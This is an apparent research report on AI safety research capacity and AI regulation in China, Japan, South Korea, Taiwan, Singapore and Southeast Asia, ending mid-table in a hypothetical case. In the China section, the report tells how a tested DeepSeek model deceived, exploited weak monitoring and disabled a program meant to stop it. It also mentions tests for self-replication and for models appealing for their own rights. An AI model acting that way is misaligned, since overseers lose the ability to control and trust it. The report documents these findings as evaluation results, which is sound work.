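Institutions in the same country differ widely in how much safety research they do. Tsinghua University in Beijing had 145 highly cited safety papers, more than any other organisation in the world. Only Carnegie Mellon University in the United States published more safety papers in total, 646 to Tsinghua's 588, and Carnegie Mellon's highly cited papers drew over twice as many citations each. About 4.1% of Tsinghua's AI papers are on safety, close to the American average. The share is 1.9% at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which publishes much more AI research. China's low ratio is therefore mostly due to institutions other than Tsinghua.

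Nanyang Technological University, which houses Singapore's safety institute, contributed 75 of the country's 165 highly cited papers. The institute took on that role only in 2024, the last year in the data, so the role can explain few of these papers. Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu are among the world's top ten companies for safety papers, but no Japanese or South Korean company is.

Much of Japan's research happens in public institutes. *Introduction to AI safety initiatives on the J-AISI Partnership* (2025), from the Japan AI Safety Institute (AISI), lists at least ten projects at three of them. One checks the output of language models against information on the web, another is a large experiment in which people evaluate AI safety, and a third supplies language data for training. AISI itself mostly writes guides, but it also published a research paper on known attacks on AI systems in June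 2025 and worked with Kyoto University on how AI laws and technical standards fit together.

Some government research never becomes a paper, so ETO would not count it. South Korea, for example, runs a competition in which domestic teams develop foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build products. The country's safety institute tests each model for performance and safety every six months. *AI safety in Japan has deeper problems than capital*, an online essay by a research engineer at a Tokyo start-up, quotes a talk in which a representative of the institute described the scheme. This regular testing could well be more useful to the Korean government than several more journal articles.

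Singapore's government also has its own applied researchers. Khoo, who leads the technical work on responsible AI at the state technology agency GovTech, lists several tools that the team has released openly, including LionGuard, which detects unsafe text in the local variety of English, and MinorBench, which tests how models respond to children. The team also turned its testing methods into tools for Singapore's entire public sector.

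### Hubs, volunteers and fellowships

A second group of researchers works mostly outside universities and worries more about catastrophic risks. In Singapore, the group is centred on the Singapore AI Safety Hub (SASH), a non-profit. The hub's first residential fellowship was due to run from 21 September to 4 December 2026. It offered S$5,000 a month (about US$3,900), free housing and up to US$30,000 of computing power per project, according to SASH's *The Singapore AI Safety Fellowship applications open*. The mentors came from Oxford, the National University of Singapore, and Tsinghua and Fudan in China, among other places, and few programmes elsewhere have both Chinese and Western mentors.

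SASH has also helped new research groups get started. One of them, Neo Research, audited the Chinese model DeepSeek v4 Pro and got coverage in the Chinese media. FAR.AI, an American safety research organisation, opened its first foreign office in Singapore in mid-2026. FutureCIO's *FAR.AI opens first international office in Singapore* (2026) reports that FAR.AI already worked with the National University of Singapore and two government agencies.

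Many people in Japan are willing to work on AI safety, but there are almost no paid jobs for them outside universities, companies and state bodies. Koskinen counts about 35 researchers at Shiba AI Lab, which has presented work at leading machine-learning conferences, and about 25 independent researchers. AI Safety Tokyo and the AI Alignment Network (ALIGN) have six board members each. ALIGN holds monthly panel talks, and AI Safety Tokyo runs study seminars and has organised conferences. About 25 more people volunteer part-time on translations, student chapters and events. Together, these groups have the equivalent of 2.5 full-time paid posts.

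The headcounts almost certainly overlap. The engineer who wrote the reply to Koskinen works at a start-up, does research with Shiba and teaches a safety course, and so could be counted in more than one group. Many volunteers have other employers. Takahashi (2024), in slides introducing ALIGN, listed posts at Keio University and the research institute RIKEN. Koskinen's figures imply a total of roughly 100 people, which is best read as an upper limit.

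Koskinen's count of 2.5 paid posts in Japan and ETO's count of 931 Japanese safety papers cover mostly different people. A Japanese professor who works on explaining medical AI is paid by a university and contributes to ETO's total, but probably wouldn't be in Koskinen's survey. Koskinen's figures are good evidence of a shortage of jobs in non-profit work on extreme risks, but weak evidence about Japanese safety research as a whole.

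Much of the training in the region uses ARENA, a course that prepares engineers for technical safety research. A programme called TARA runs it in Tokyo with three part-time teaching assistants. According to the engineer's essay, one class there has more than 20 students, and there are new classes in Taipei and Hong Kong. The Tokyo class has at least eight times as many students as Japan's non-profits have paid posts. Students who want to stay in the field mostly have to find a job at a company or university, or leave the country.

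There is little evidence about where these people go. Koskinen knows roughly a dozen people who came to Japan from abroad, did independent research for around six months, failed to get funding and left the field, and guesses that the true number is two to four times higher. Researchers in the community submitted 20 to 25 grant applications in 2026 and won only small sums for event venues. The sample is one person's contacts and leaves out anyone who found a good job and stopped coming to meetings.

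Higher pay gives people a reason to go to the United States. According to Koskinen, mid-career researchers in Japan earn about $40,000 a year on average, while entry-level safety research jobs in the United States pay $80,000 to $110,000. The Singapore fellowship also pays more than the Japanese average, at the equivalent of about $47,000 a year plus housing. The engineer argues that no middle power in Asia can match American or Chinese salaries, but admits to not knowing what Chinese AI companies pay.

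The two Tokyo writers disagree about the remedy. Koskinen wants money first. The engineer argues that more money won't help Japan until it picks a research speciality, as Singapore has done with methods for verifying AI systems, because ambitious people move to places with interesting problems. But Singapore offered money and a strategy at the same time, so it's hard to tell which one mattered. The engineer also points out that FAR.AI's office opened weeks after Singapore published its research priorities in July 2026, but concedes that the priorities may not have led to the opening. They probably didn't, since FAR.AI was already working with Singapore's cybersecurity agency in 2025. Koskinen also proposes a local non-profit that would apply for Western grants on everyone's behalf and pass the money on, because winning a single grant can take a total of 50 to 200 hours of work.

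### Who helped write the Singapore Consensus

Singapore's research priorities are the work of an international group. In May 2026 the government hosted its second scientific meeting on AI safety, and two months later Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) published the resulting document, known as the Singapore Consensus. It divides safety research into four areas:

- assessing risks before and after a model's release
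- building systems that are reliable and secure
- monitoring and controlling systems once they are in use
- helping society withstand failures and misuse, which became a separate area in 2026.

The document also sets out ten principles for AI agents, such as giving an agent no more access than it needs and making sure people can interrupt it. Several of the priorities, such as open-weight models, suit countries that have no frontier developer. Bengio and colleagues put these models, which anyone can download, three to twelve months behind the best closed models. A university in Bandung or Hanoi could study their weaknesses without an American company's permission.

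The list of about 120 contributors is a rough guide to who takes part in this kind of research. Close to 30 are at Singaporean institutions and about 20 are at Chinese ones, including Tsinghua, the Shanghai AI Lab, Alibaba and Huawei. South Korea's safety institute has two people on the list and Japan's has one. No one on the list is affiliated with an institution in Indonesia, Vietnam, Thailand, Malaysia or the Philippines, which together have about 600 million people.

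Hosts invite people they know, and many of the Singaporeans are officials who ran the meeting, so the list overstates Singapore's role in the field. It also understates Japan's, since three Japanese public institutes do safety research and none appears on it. But the organisers had good reason to include people from Southeast Asia. *Strengthening global AI safety*, a post about the 2025 Consensus on the OECD's AI policy site, presents Singapore as a channel for Southeast Asia's views. If the region's five larger countries had well-known safety laboratories, at least one would probably be on the list.

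### Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Thailand and Vietnam

None of these five countries appears in any of ETO's top-ten tables, so each had at most 931 safety papers in six years and at most 99 highly cited ones. Their actual totals may be far lower. ETO's *Documentation* for its safety labels explains that they have been released for OpenAlex, a free database of research papers, so anyone with the time could count each country's papers. The count would be an inexpensive way to improve a debate that now relies heavily on testimony.

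The Philippines has the most visible civil-society groups of the five, although they work mainly on policy. Three members of Safe AI Philippines (SAIPH) have advised a congressional working group on AI legislation. In July 2026 SAIPH proposed a national institute to audit AI systems and set standards. A legislative researcher who graduated from its training programme helped get the phrase "catastrophic risks of AI" into the congressional record. These achievements show political access more than technical capacity, and the account of them comes from the essay by the Tokyo engineer, who admires the group.

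AI Safety Asia, the non-profit behind the survey by Chua and colleagues, was founded in 2024 and works across the region. It organises meetings, does policy research and trains officials. It is small enough to have sought US$60,000 from donors to hold one ministerial session at the 2026 summit in New Delhi and follow it up. Its 12-week fellowship for junior researchers and government staff began with the Philippines and Indonesia, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *AISA Governance Academy*. Graduates should be better at drafting a policy or questioning a vendor, but twelve weeks of governance training won't teach a civil servant to design a model evaluation.

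These countries have their clearest advantage in technical work when testing AI in local languages, since a tester in Hanoi will notice problems in Vietnamese that one in London won't. Singapore organises much of this testing. Its 2026 red-teaming challenge brought in people from 14 Asia-Pacific countries to see whether AI applications would leak private data when prompted in English and in regional languages. The testers found inconsistent security and inadequate protection across languages, according to Singapore AISI's web page *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). The challenge is good evidence that the region has people who can find such faults, but a single event doesn't provide them with lasting work, and someone has to repeat the tests whenever a company updates its model.

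### AI literacy is a different skill

Programmes that teach the public about AI are far larger. AI Ready ASEAN, run by the ASEAN Foundation, has reached more than 11 million people, including 2.3 million in the Philippines, according to Gadgets Magazine's *AI Ready ASEAN reaches 11 million people and launches its next phase* (2026). The next phase runs until the end of 2028 and is for about 1.7 million students.

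Southeast Asia may still lack AI skills even though literacy training has reached 11 million people. Learning to doubt a chatbot's answer, or to recognise a cloned voice on the phone, protects a student against some common harms but doesn't prepare them to test a model. A safety researcher needs programming, statistics and usually months of supervised practice. The 11 million figure also counts everyone reached, whether or not they finished a course or passed a test. Literacy training may still prevent more fraud per dollar than research would, especially in a country with no AI developers. But it can't supply the staff for a testing team, so a government that wants one will have to recruit from a pool closer in size to the Tokyo class of 20.

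## Does China fit the claim?

In China, a company can't offer a chatbot to the public until the internet regulator has accepted it. Japan's and Singapore's safety institutes have no such power, so China looks like the clearest exception to the claim about regulatory preparedness. The extent of the exception depends on what the regulator checks.

### The rules and their enforcement

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has regulated AI one use at a time. Its rules on algorithms that recommend news, videos or products date from March 2022, according to the law firm Han Kun's *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026). Companies must let users switch off personalised recommendations and must file with the CAC any algorithm that could sway public opinion. Rules on synthetic text, voices, images and video followed in January 2023, and rules on generative AI services for the public took effect that August.

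Since September 2025, providers have had to label AI-generated content both with a notice that people can see or hear and in the file's metadata. In April 2026, the CAC and four other agencies issued rules on chatbots that imitate people, such as AI companions. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) describes the final version as softer than the draft overall but stricter on protecting children. Rules on AI agents followed in May.

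Officials enforce these rules, so Gobind's complaint about laws that are only strong on paper doesn't apply here. In the first phase of a 2026 campaign, they dealt with more than 14,000 AI products and removed over 6 million pieces of illegal content, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). The CAC can take down services that haven't filed, and Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) reports that the founder of one companion app, Alien Chat, faces criminal prosecution over pornographic content its AI produced.

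### How a company files a model

The official texts explain little about how filing works. Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a pseudonymous article for the newsletter ChinaTalk, pieced the process together from documents and from interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024. Sabio (2026), in *What is China’s AIGC Filing?*, gives a newer account for a firm that sells help with filing to foreign companies. Together they describe roughly these steps:

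1. The company registers its algorithm, which is largely a formality.
2. If it has built or fine-tuned a model, or runs one itself, it prepares a full filing. This describes the model and its training data and includes the results of the company's own safety tests. An app that only calls a model already on file needs a lighter registration.
3. The company submits the filing to the CAC office in its province and gives officials test accounts.
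4. Officials, or outside agencies working for the CAC, question the model directly. If they don't like the answers, the company adjusts the model and they test it again, sometimes over several rounds.
5. The central CAC gives final approval, and the company displays its filing number in the product.

The process usually takes two to five months, according to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape*. On step 4, Bit Wise's sources disagreed about whether provincial offices test models themselves or just forward the paperwork, and none identified the outside agencies.

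Scholars have also disagreed about whether this is a registration or a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang wrote that many companies merely register their security assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment argued that officials in practice run a licensing system, because they withhold acceptance until a model satisfies them. Bit Wise's evidence supports Sheehan's view, at least for public chatbots. A company never fails outright, because it can always change the model and try again, but the process can take a long time.

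By August 2024 companies had successfully filed 190 models. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) puts the total at 748 by the end of 2025, and Sabio gives 988 for 30 June 2026, plus 598 apps with the lighter registration. Companies filed about 40 new models a month in the first half of 2026, slightly more than in 2025. The 14,000 products in the enforcement campaign far outnumber these 1,586 filings and registrations, so it is likely that many products reach the public without either.

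Nobody outside the government knows how many filings stall, because the CAC publishes only the successful ones. It is also unclear how thorough the reviews are. One lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024 that the CAC was struggling to keep up and might reserve full testing for high-risk models. The CAC has accepted about 800 more filings since then. It may have hired more testers or made the average review lighter, but it is hard to tell which without staffing figures.

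### What the tests cover

The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard in force since November 2025, sets the technical baseline and lists 31 risks that a model's output might contain. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", including subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography and false information. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as leaking trade secrets, and seven are harms to other people's rights, health or privacy. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medicine.

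A company must write at least 2,000 test questions and update them every month. It needs at least 50 for each of the 17 risks in the first two groups, which cover values and discrimination, and at least 20 for each of the other risks. Values and discrimination therefore account for at least 850 questions, or 43% of the minimum. The company also needs 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. Those it should answer include questions about China's political system and history, so a model can't pass by refusing to discuss politics.

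None of the 31 risks is about what a model can do. A recipe for a bomb would probably count as terrorist content, but there is no test of whether a model can break into a computer network, copy itself or resist being shut down. At least 90% of sampled answers must be free of the listed risks. That threshold is tolerable for rude or inaccurate text but too low for more dangerous output, because a model that gave workable instructions for a biological weapon one time in ten could pass.

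The standard does include some technical security requirements. Developers must regularly inspect their models for back doors, which Japan's institute lacks the people and money to test for. They must also watch for attacks on their models and repeat their safety assessment after important updates. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek and MiniMax helped draft the standard, alongside universities and a police research institute, so the leading companies have engineers who understand it. The American editors of the English translation doubt that regulators can enforce the stricter parts while companies compete so hard and release models so quickly.

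How much of this counts as AI safety work is partly a political question. The Chinese word 安全 means both safety and security, and China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that parts of the state's approach are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". Suppressing political speech doesn't prevent harm in the sense used here. But 23 of the 31 risks fall outside the "core values" group, and several inside it, such as terrorism, would worry any government. The system therefore includes both censorship and safety work.

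The filing system also starts late. ChinaTalk notes that it was built to monitor AI's effect on public debate and social stability within China, so it leaves out military research, overseas operations and models that companies use internally. The registry shows few updates to models already on file. A developer could lose control of a model during internal use, months before having any reason to contact the CAC.

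Chinese officials discuss loss of control. The government added it to its voluntary AI Safety Governance Framework in 2025, and a Shanghai researcher quoted by China Daily called the change a "major leap". A third version followed in September 2026. That month, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter reported that the regulator had flagged loss of control and biological risks. But Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reported that a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term.

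### Who tests for dangerous capabilities

The Shanghai AI Laboratory has the most detailed public programme. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested models there for five dangers: cyberattacks, manipulating people, deceiving people, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication. The British institute and the big American developers worry about similar dangers, which are very different from the 31 risks in the filing standard.

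The laboratory developed the framework in the title with Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that specialises in AI safety. They published it in 2025 and issued version 2.0 in July 2026. It sets two thresholds for each danger, a yellow line as an early warning and a red line for intolerable risk. A developer whose model stays below the yellow line can release it as usual and keep monitoring it. Between the lines, the developer should strengthen its protections and limit how people can use the model. Past the red line, it should suspend development, deployment or both. The suspension rule would be demanding if anyone enforced it, but the framework is voluntary.

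In 2025 the laboratory's tests found no model past a red line, but that result is now old. Concordia AI separately monitors models from several countries, and *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* describes record risk scores. The highest score rose 50% in a year for loss of control and 38% for biological risks. In August 2026 Concordia reported that its scores had since risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

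The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank inside the industry ministry, is closer to government. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT invites companies to sign up for its assessments. Its testing platform has mostly covered topics such as gender bias, violence and public morality, though one benchmark apparently checked whether a model appealed for its own rights.

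The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI) also helps shape policy advice. Its researchers helped write the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which ranks crime, false information and failures in critical systems as the most pressing risks. For harms that would be hard to reverse, the paper recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment, with thresholds set in advance. The CAC's filing process doesn't require this.

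Abroad, China presents the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, as its counterpart to foreign safety institutes. Its Chinese name describes it as a research network, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that there was little public information about it. The association's existence does not show that China has 90 specialists working in a body like Britain's institute.

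The overlap between these bodies may matter more than any one of them. Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs a new national standards group on AI safety whose vice-chairs include people from CAICT and the police research institute. At its first meeting Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance", according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. The researchers who run the dangerous-capability tests therefore have a direct way to get those tests into the filing standard. The standards committee's priorities for 2026 include the safety of agents, but most concern classification, data protection and chatbots that imitate people.

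There seems to be no public total for China's spending on any of this, and no public budget or headcount for these bodies to compare with Japan's 8.8 billion yen or Britain's £66 million. The filing system also moves much of the cost to companies, which must each write the questions, keep a library of at least 10,000 banned or suspect keywords and employ people to monitor the output. With nearly 1,000 models on file, this could add up to a lot of safety spending, in the broad sense, that would not appear in a government budget.

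### What developers publish

Chinese developers publish very little about their safety tests. The American research firm SemiAnalysis checked 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that only 31 had a published safety result specific to that model, and only nine had one by launch.

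The 3.6% probably makes the companies look worse than they are, because it gives a minor release the same weight as a flagship model and goes back to 2021, before chatbots were common. The companies may also have run tests that they didn't publish. The filing rules require them to test any model they offer to the Chinese public, at least for content. But outsiders can't check private results, and a foreign company that downloads a Chinese model can't see the filing.

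The broadest outside grades come from an American non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators. The highest possible score is 4.3, for an A+. Four of the six categories appear here beside the overall grades:

| Company | Score | Overall | Current harms | Risk assessment | Information sharing | Existential safety |
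|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | C+ | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C | C+ | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | C+ | B- | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D- | D+ | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | C- | F | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | C- | F | D | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | D- | F |

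The three Chinese companies average 0.74, practically the same as the 0.77 average for Meta, xAI and the French company Mistral. China has no company in the top group, but the large gap is between the three American developers in that group and everyone else, so the index is weak evidence of a specifically Chinese failing.

The Chinese companies do best on current harms, where Z.ai and Alibaba beat Meta, xAI and Mistral. All three Chinese companies fail on risk assessment. One would expect this pattern from companies whose regulator tests them rigorously on content but barely at all on dangerous capabilities, although three companies are too few to prove that the regulator is the cause.

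A Chinese developer could fairly object that the index rewards publication. Ten of the 37 indicators measure information sharing, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) explains that reviewers relied largely on public material plus a survey. A company would get no credit for test results it gave only to the CAC. Companies could describe such work in the survey, but Alibaba and DeepSeek didn't answer it. Z.ai did, and its overall grade still fell from D to D-.

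### How Chinese developers and testers have responded

In August 2026 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) compared to the best American models. Z.ai planned to let anyone download the model, and publicly argued that defenders need open tools as much as attackers do. There is some evidence for this, since the American company Hugging Face used an earlier Z.ai model to investigate a security breach after American models refused to help.

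Z.ai also delayed the download and restricted the most sensitive hacking features to security partners it had vetted. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, quoted in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly citing safety as the reason for such a delay. But the delay only postpones the risk. Z.ai accepts that it can't control how people modify the model once they have it, and they could remove its safeguards.

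Chinese testers don't contradict the Western grades much. Concordia's monitoring gave the GPT and Claude models consistently low risk scores, while the scores for DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax jumped before falling back. In October 2026 a Chinese safety group found that DeepSeek's latest model had better safety controls than earlier ones, as AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports. But during long tasks it could still obey instructions to deceive, exploit weak monitoring and turn off a program designed to stop it, none of which is on the list of 31 risks.

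This agreement makes it hard to dismiss the low grades as American bias. It also shows that China, unlike most countries in the region, has people who can find these faults without foreign help.

### Which parts of the claim hold

China regulates what chatbots say to the public, so the claim that governments can't regulate AI is wrong on that point. The CAC writes binding rules, checks models before launch and punishes companies that ignore the rules. The claim is mostly right for dangerous capabilities, because the filing standard has no test for them and the frameworks that cover them are voluntary. That gap should be easier to close in China than in Japan or Malaysia, because China wouldn't need a new regulator. It would only need to add tests to a process that companies already go through, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory has already written some.

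The claim about skills is wrong if measured by total output, since only the United States publishes more safety research than China. But safety's share of Chinese AI research is about half the world average. The evidence on developers supports the critics more strongly, though it would equally support the same criticism of Meta or Mistral. The Chinese state publishes no budget for AI safety, so nobody can show whether it underinvests.

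## Can Japan, South Korea and Taiwan enforce their AI laws?

China's internet regulator can keep a chatbot off the market until it approves of the chatbot's answers. The AI laws of Japan, South Korea and Taiwan give no one that power. South Korea's science ministry can order a company to stop or correct a breach, but the largest fine is about $20,000, and the ministry is postponing most fines until at least January 2027. Japan's government can investigate and give advice. Taiwan's law places no duties on companies.

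### Article 16 of Japan's AI Act

Japan's parliament passed the AI Act in May 2025, and the law took full effect that September. It is mostly about promoting AI. The Cabinet Office administers it for a headquarters made up of the prime minister and the whole cabinet. A council of about forty officials from different ministries sits below the headquarters, according to White & Case's *Japan's first AI legislation becomes law*. These officials coordinate policy, and the law creates no inspectors.

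Article 7 requires companies that use AI or sell AI products to cooperate with government measures. Universities only have to try. Article 16 lets the government investigate, roughly in this order:

1. Officials collect information about AI trends, or analyse a case in which someone's misuse of AI has infringed people's rights.
2. They ask the companies involved for information. A company that refuses faces no penalty.
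3. They give guidance or advice, or take "other necessary measures". According to Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*, a guide by practising lawyers, the government may also publish information about the case.

Officials can't use Japan's AI law to seize documents, inspect an office, order a change or fine anyone. But bad publicity could still hurt a company that sells to Japanese banks or ministries, so Article 16 works best on companies that care about their reputation in Japan.

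Elon Musk's company X was a harder case. In January 2026 several governments were investigating its chatbot, Grok, over sexualised images. The Vibes' *Japan launches probe into X's AI service Grok over inappropriate image concerns* (2026) reports that Kimi Onoda, then the minister for AI strategy, had asked X for immediate improvements and received no reply. *Japan rebukes X over Grok sexual deepfake images, promises action* (Kwaak, 2026) reports that the government threatened "all possible measures". However, the AI Act let the government do little more than give advice.

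Companies other than X may also have been slow to answer. In November 2026 a Cabinet Office working group wrote that some companies had refused to cooperate with Article 16 inquiries, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る* (2026). It didn't name them or describe the inquiries.

Members of the group had pointed out other gaps at their first meeting in October, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討* (2026). Article 16 assumes that someone's rights have already been harmed, so it is unclear whether officials can ask for a report when harm is only likely. Japan's industry-specific laws mostly cover the use of AI, leaving out the development and testing of models.

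### What "responsible agile governance" means

*Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026) sets out "responsible agile governance" as the government's answer to growing risks. "Agile" means that officials keep revising the rules as the technology changes, instead of trying to write lasting ones at the start. The plan combines laws and guidelines with technical controls inside AI models and better management inside organisations, including clear decisions about who is responsible when something goes wrong.

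In practice, the July 2026 plan mostly gives the government more work:

- The Cabinet Office is to run Article 16 inquiries in a "more agile manner" and keep reviewing the AI Act itself.
- The headquarters is to collect incident reports and test results in one place and prompt ministries to check whether their own rules still work.
- The safety institute is to hire more technical staff, evaluate frontier models and pass its results to ministries that can act on them.
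- People harmed by AI are to get better access to advice.

Companies' participation remains voluntary. The plan names a lead ministry for most of the governance measures but sets no deadlines or staffing targets, so it would be hard to show that the government had fallen short. But the review of the law moved quickly, and a government panel had outlined a bill by 27 November, four and a half months after the plan.

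### Japan's proposed penalties

The bill would require providers of advanced AI services, expected to include OpenAI and Anthropic, to take measures against cyberattacks, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026). Under the working group's outline from nine days earlier, providers of high-performance AI would have to take safety measures, report serious harm and answer the government's requests for information. The government could recommend changes and then order them, and the safety institute would get a larger role.

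The penalties would be indirect. A company could be punished for ignoring the government's demands after neglecting its safety measures, but not for the neglect itself. This would address the problem officials had with Article 16, under which companies could ignore them without penalty. It would deter carelessness less, since a company could wait for the government to notice before acting.

Faisal (2026), in *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth*, reports fines of up to 100 million yen (about $628,000), on-site inspections and up to a year in prison. The working group's outline gave no amounts, and parliament could still change the reported figures.

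The outline says foreign services should fall under the law if enough people in Japan use them, but it doesn't specify how capable a model must be to be covered or how officials would make a company in California comply. One member of the group warned that if Japan can't enforce the rules abroad, the burden will fall on Japanese companies, and SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer, made a similar complaint. Anthropic told the group that voluntary efforts by developers were not enough and supported government oversight of the most advanced developers, while Google asked the group to avoid duties that apply before a model's release.

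A separate panel on liability first met on 24 November to discuss issues including who is responsible when an AI agent places an order that exceeds its owner's budget. It plans to settle its basic approach by the end of the year, according to 日本時事新聞's *AIが予算超えの注文をしたら誰の責任か* (2026).

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's law is the strictest of the three. Parliament passed it in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026, with the Ministry of Science and ICT in charge. It covers foreign companies whose services affect the Korean market and puts duties on three kinds of AI.

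**Generative AI.** Providers must tell users in advance that they are dealing with AI and must label what it produces.

**High-impact AI** is AI used in fields such as lending that could seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. Providers need to manage the risks, have a person oversee the system and be able to explain its results. The law also encourages them to assess the system's impact. According to Chambers' summary of the draft decree, an assessment identifies who the system might affect, which of their rights are at stake and how serious the effects could be.

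Providers can decide for themselves whether a system is high-impact, or they can ask the government, according to the Korean law firm Shin & Kim. A lender might therefore conclude that its credit model only assists human staff and falls outside the rules. Such claims need checking, but the eight people who handle high-impact AI at the responsible agency all have other duties.

Article 32 requires safety measures for the most powerful AI systems. According to the law firm Baker Botts, the ministry's draft notice sets a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations in training and adds criteria based on risk. Developers of systems above the threshold must identify and reduce risks throughout a system's life, manage incidents and send the results to the ministry.

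That threshold is very high. Reaching it would take more than nine months on 10,000 advanced AI chips if each performed 400 trillion useful operations a second. By a common rule of thumb, training computation is six times the number of parameters (the values a model learns) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with 30 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens would use 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations, under 2% of the threshold. A model with 500 billion parameters would need about 33 trillion tokens to reach it.

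Developers rarely publish enough information to show which models meet the threshold. Those that do are likely to come from the largest American and Chinese developers, and South Korea's own models are probably all well below it. The threshold may also become a worse guide to danger, because developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing power. A member of Japan's working group made this point in October and argued for measuring models' abilities as well as computing power.

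### Fines and the grace period

The largest fine under South Korea's AI law is 30 million won, or about $20,300. Companies can be fined for refusing an inspection, ignoring a corrective order or failing to appoint a representative in the country, according to Cooley (2026). Chambers also lists failing to give users the required notice. There are no criminal penalties, and officials say they will normally issue an order first and fine a company only if it ignores the order, as Slashdot's *South Korea Launches Landmark Laws To Regulate AI* reports.

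South Korea's maximum fine of 30 million won is trivial for a big developer. Under the draft decree, a foreign company must appoint a local representative if it has total revenue of 1 trillion won, AI revenue of 10 billion won or a million daily users in South Korea, according to Mondaq. The maximum fine is 0.003% of that total revenue threshold. The EU can fine the maker of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide sales or €15 million.

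South Korea's requirement to appoint a local representative may matter more than its fine, because officials will have someone in the country to whom they can send an order. The Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives* names two of the companies that will need one. The South Korean ministry can also order a company to suspend a breach, but the penalty for ignoring that order is the same small fine. Japan's AI Act does not require a local representative.

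Even this is mostly on hold for now. The US International Trade Administration reports that the ministry is deferring investigations and fines for at least a year, except in cases of serious harm such as loss of life or human rights violations. It may extend the grace period. The duties still apply, because the ministry rejected calls to suspend them (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*).

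The ministry's most visible work so far has been advice. It has published guidelines on all the main duties and set up a help desk run by a software industry association. That should help small companies that don't know whether the law covers them. But it gives little evidence of whether the ministry could investigate a large foreign developer that refused to cooperate.

### Taiwan's AI Basic Act

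Taiwan's legislature passed its AI Basic Act on 23 December 2025, and it took effect on 14 January 2026. The Act has only 20 clauses, according to Stanford FSI's *Taiwan's AI Basic Act Can Be a Model for Asia*. They set out principles such as privacy, transparency and accountability, and direct the government to promote AI while protecting people's rights. Li and Hsiung write in *AI Watch* that the law imposes no obligations on the private sector.

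Taiwan's rules for companies are supposed to come later. The Ministry of Digital Affairs has to write a framework for classifying AI by risk, according to Baker McKenzie (2026), and Tseng's *AI Basic Act* describes the law as groundwork for future legislation. Until those rules exist, the AI Basic Act places no obligations on a hospital or bank, which must still follow older laws on health, finance and personal data.

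Taiwan's lead agency for AI is the National Science and Technology Council, which mostly funds research and runs science parks and has little experience of policing companies. This matters little now because Taiwan has no binding AI rules to enforce, but once it writes them, it will have to decide which agencies inspect which companies. One option is to leave enforcement to the ministries that already supervise each industry.

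Taiwan's AI law requires a national AI committee, but the cabinet did not announce one until May 2026, four months after the law took effect. The premier chairs the committee, and the science council is to draft Taiwan's first national AI development guidelines for it, according to Focus Taiwan. The Taipei Times (2026) describes the committee's role as promoting and overseeing AI, the same mix of aims as Japan's AI headquarters.

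### One faulty chatbot and three governments

Suppose an American company with no office in Asia has a chatbot with two million daily users in each of Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The company used 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train the model. After an update, the chatbot sometimes recommends ten times the safe dose of a common painkiller when people ask in Japanese, Korean or Chinese. Several users die, and the company doesn't respond to emails.

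This is roughly what each government could do under its AI law today:

| | Japan | South Korea | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand information | Ask, with no penalty for refusal | Demand records and inspect if it suspects a breach | No power over the company |
| Test the model | Test the public version | Test the public version | Test the public version |
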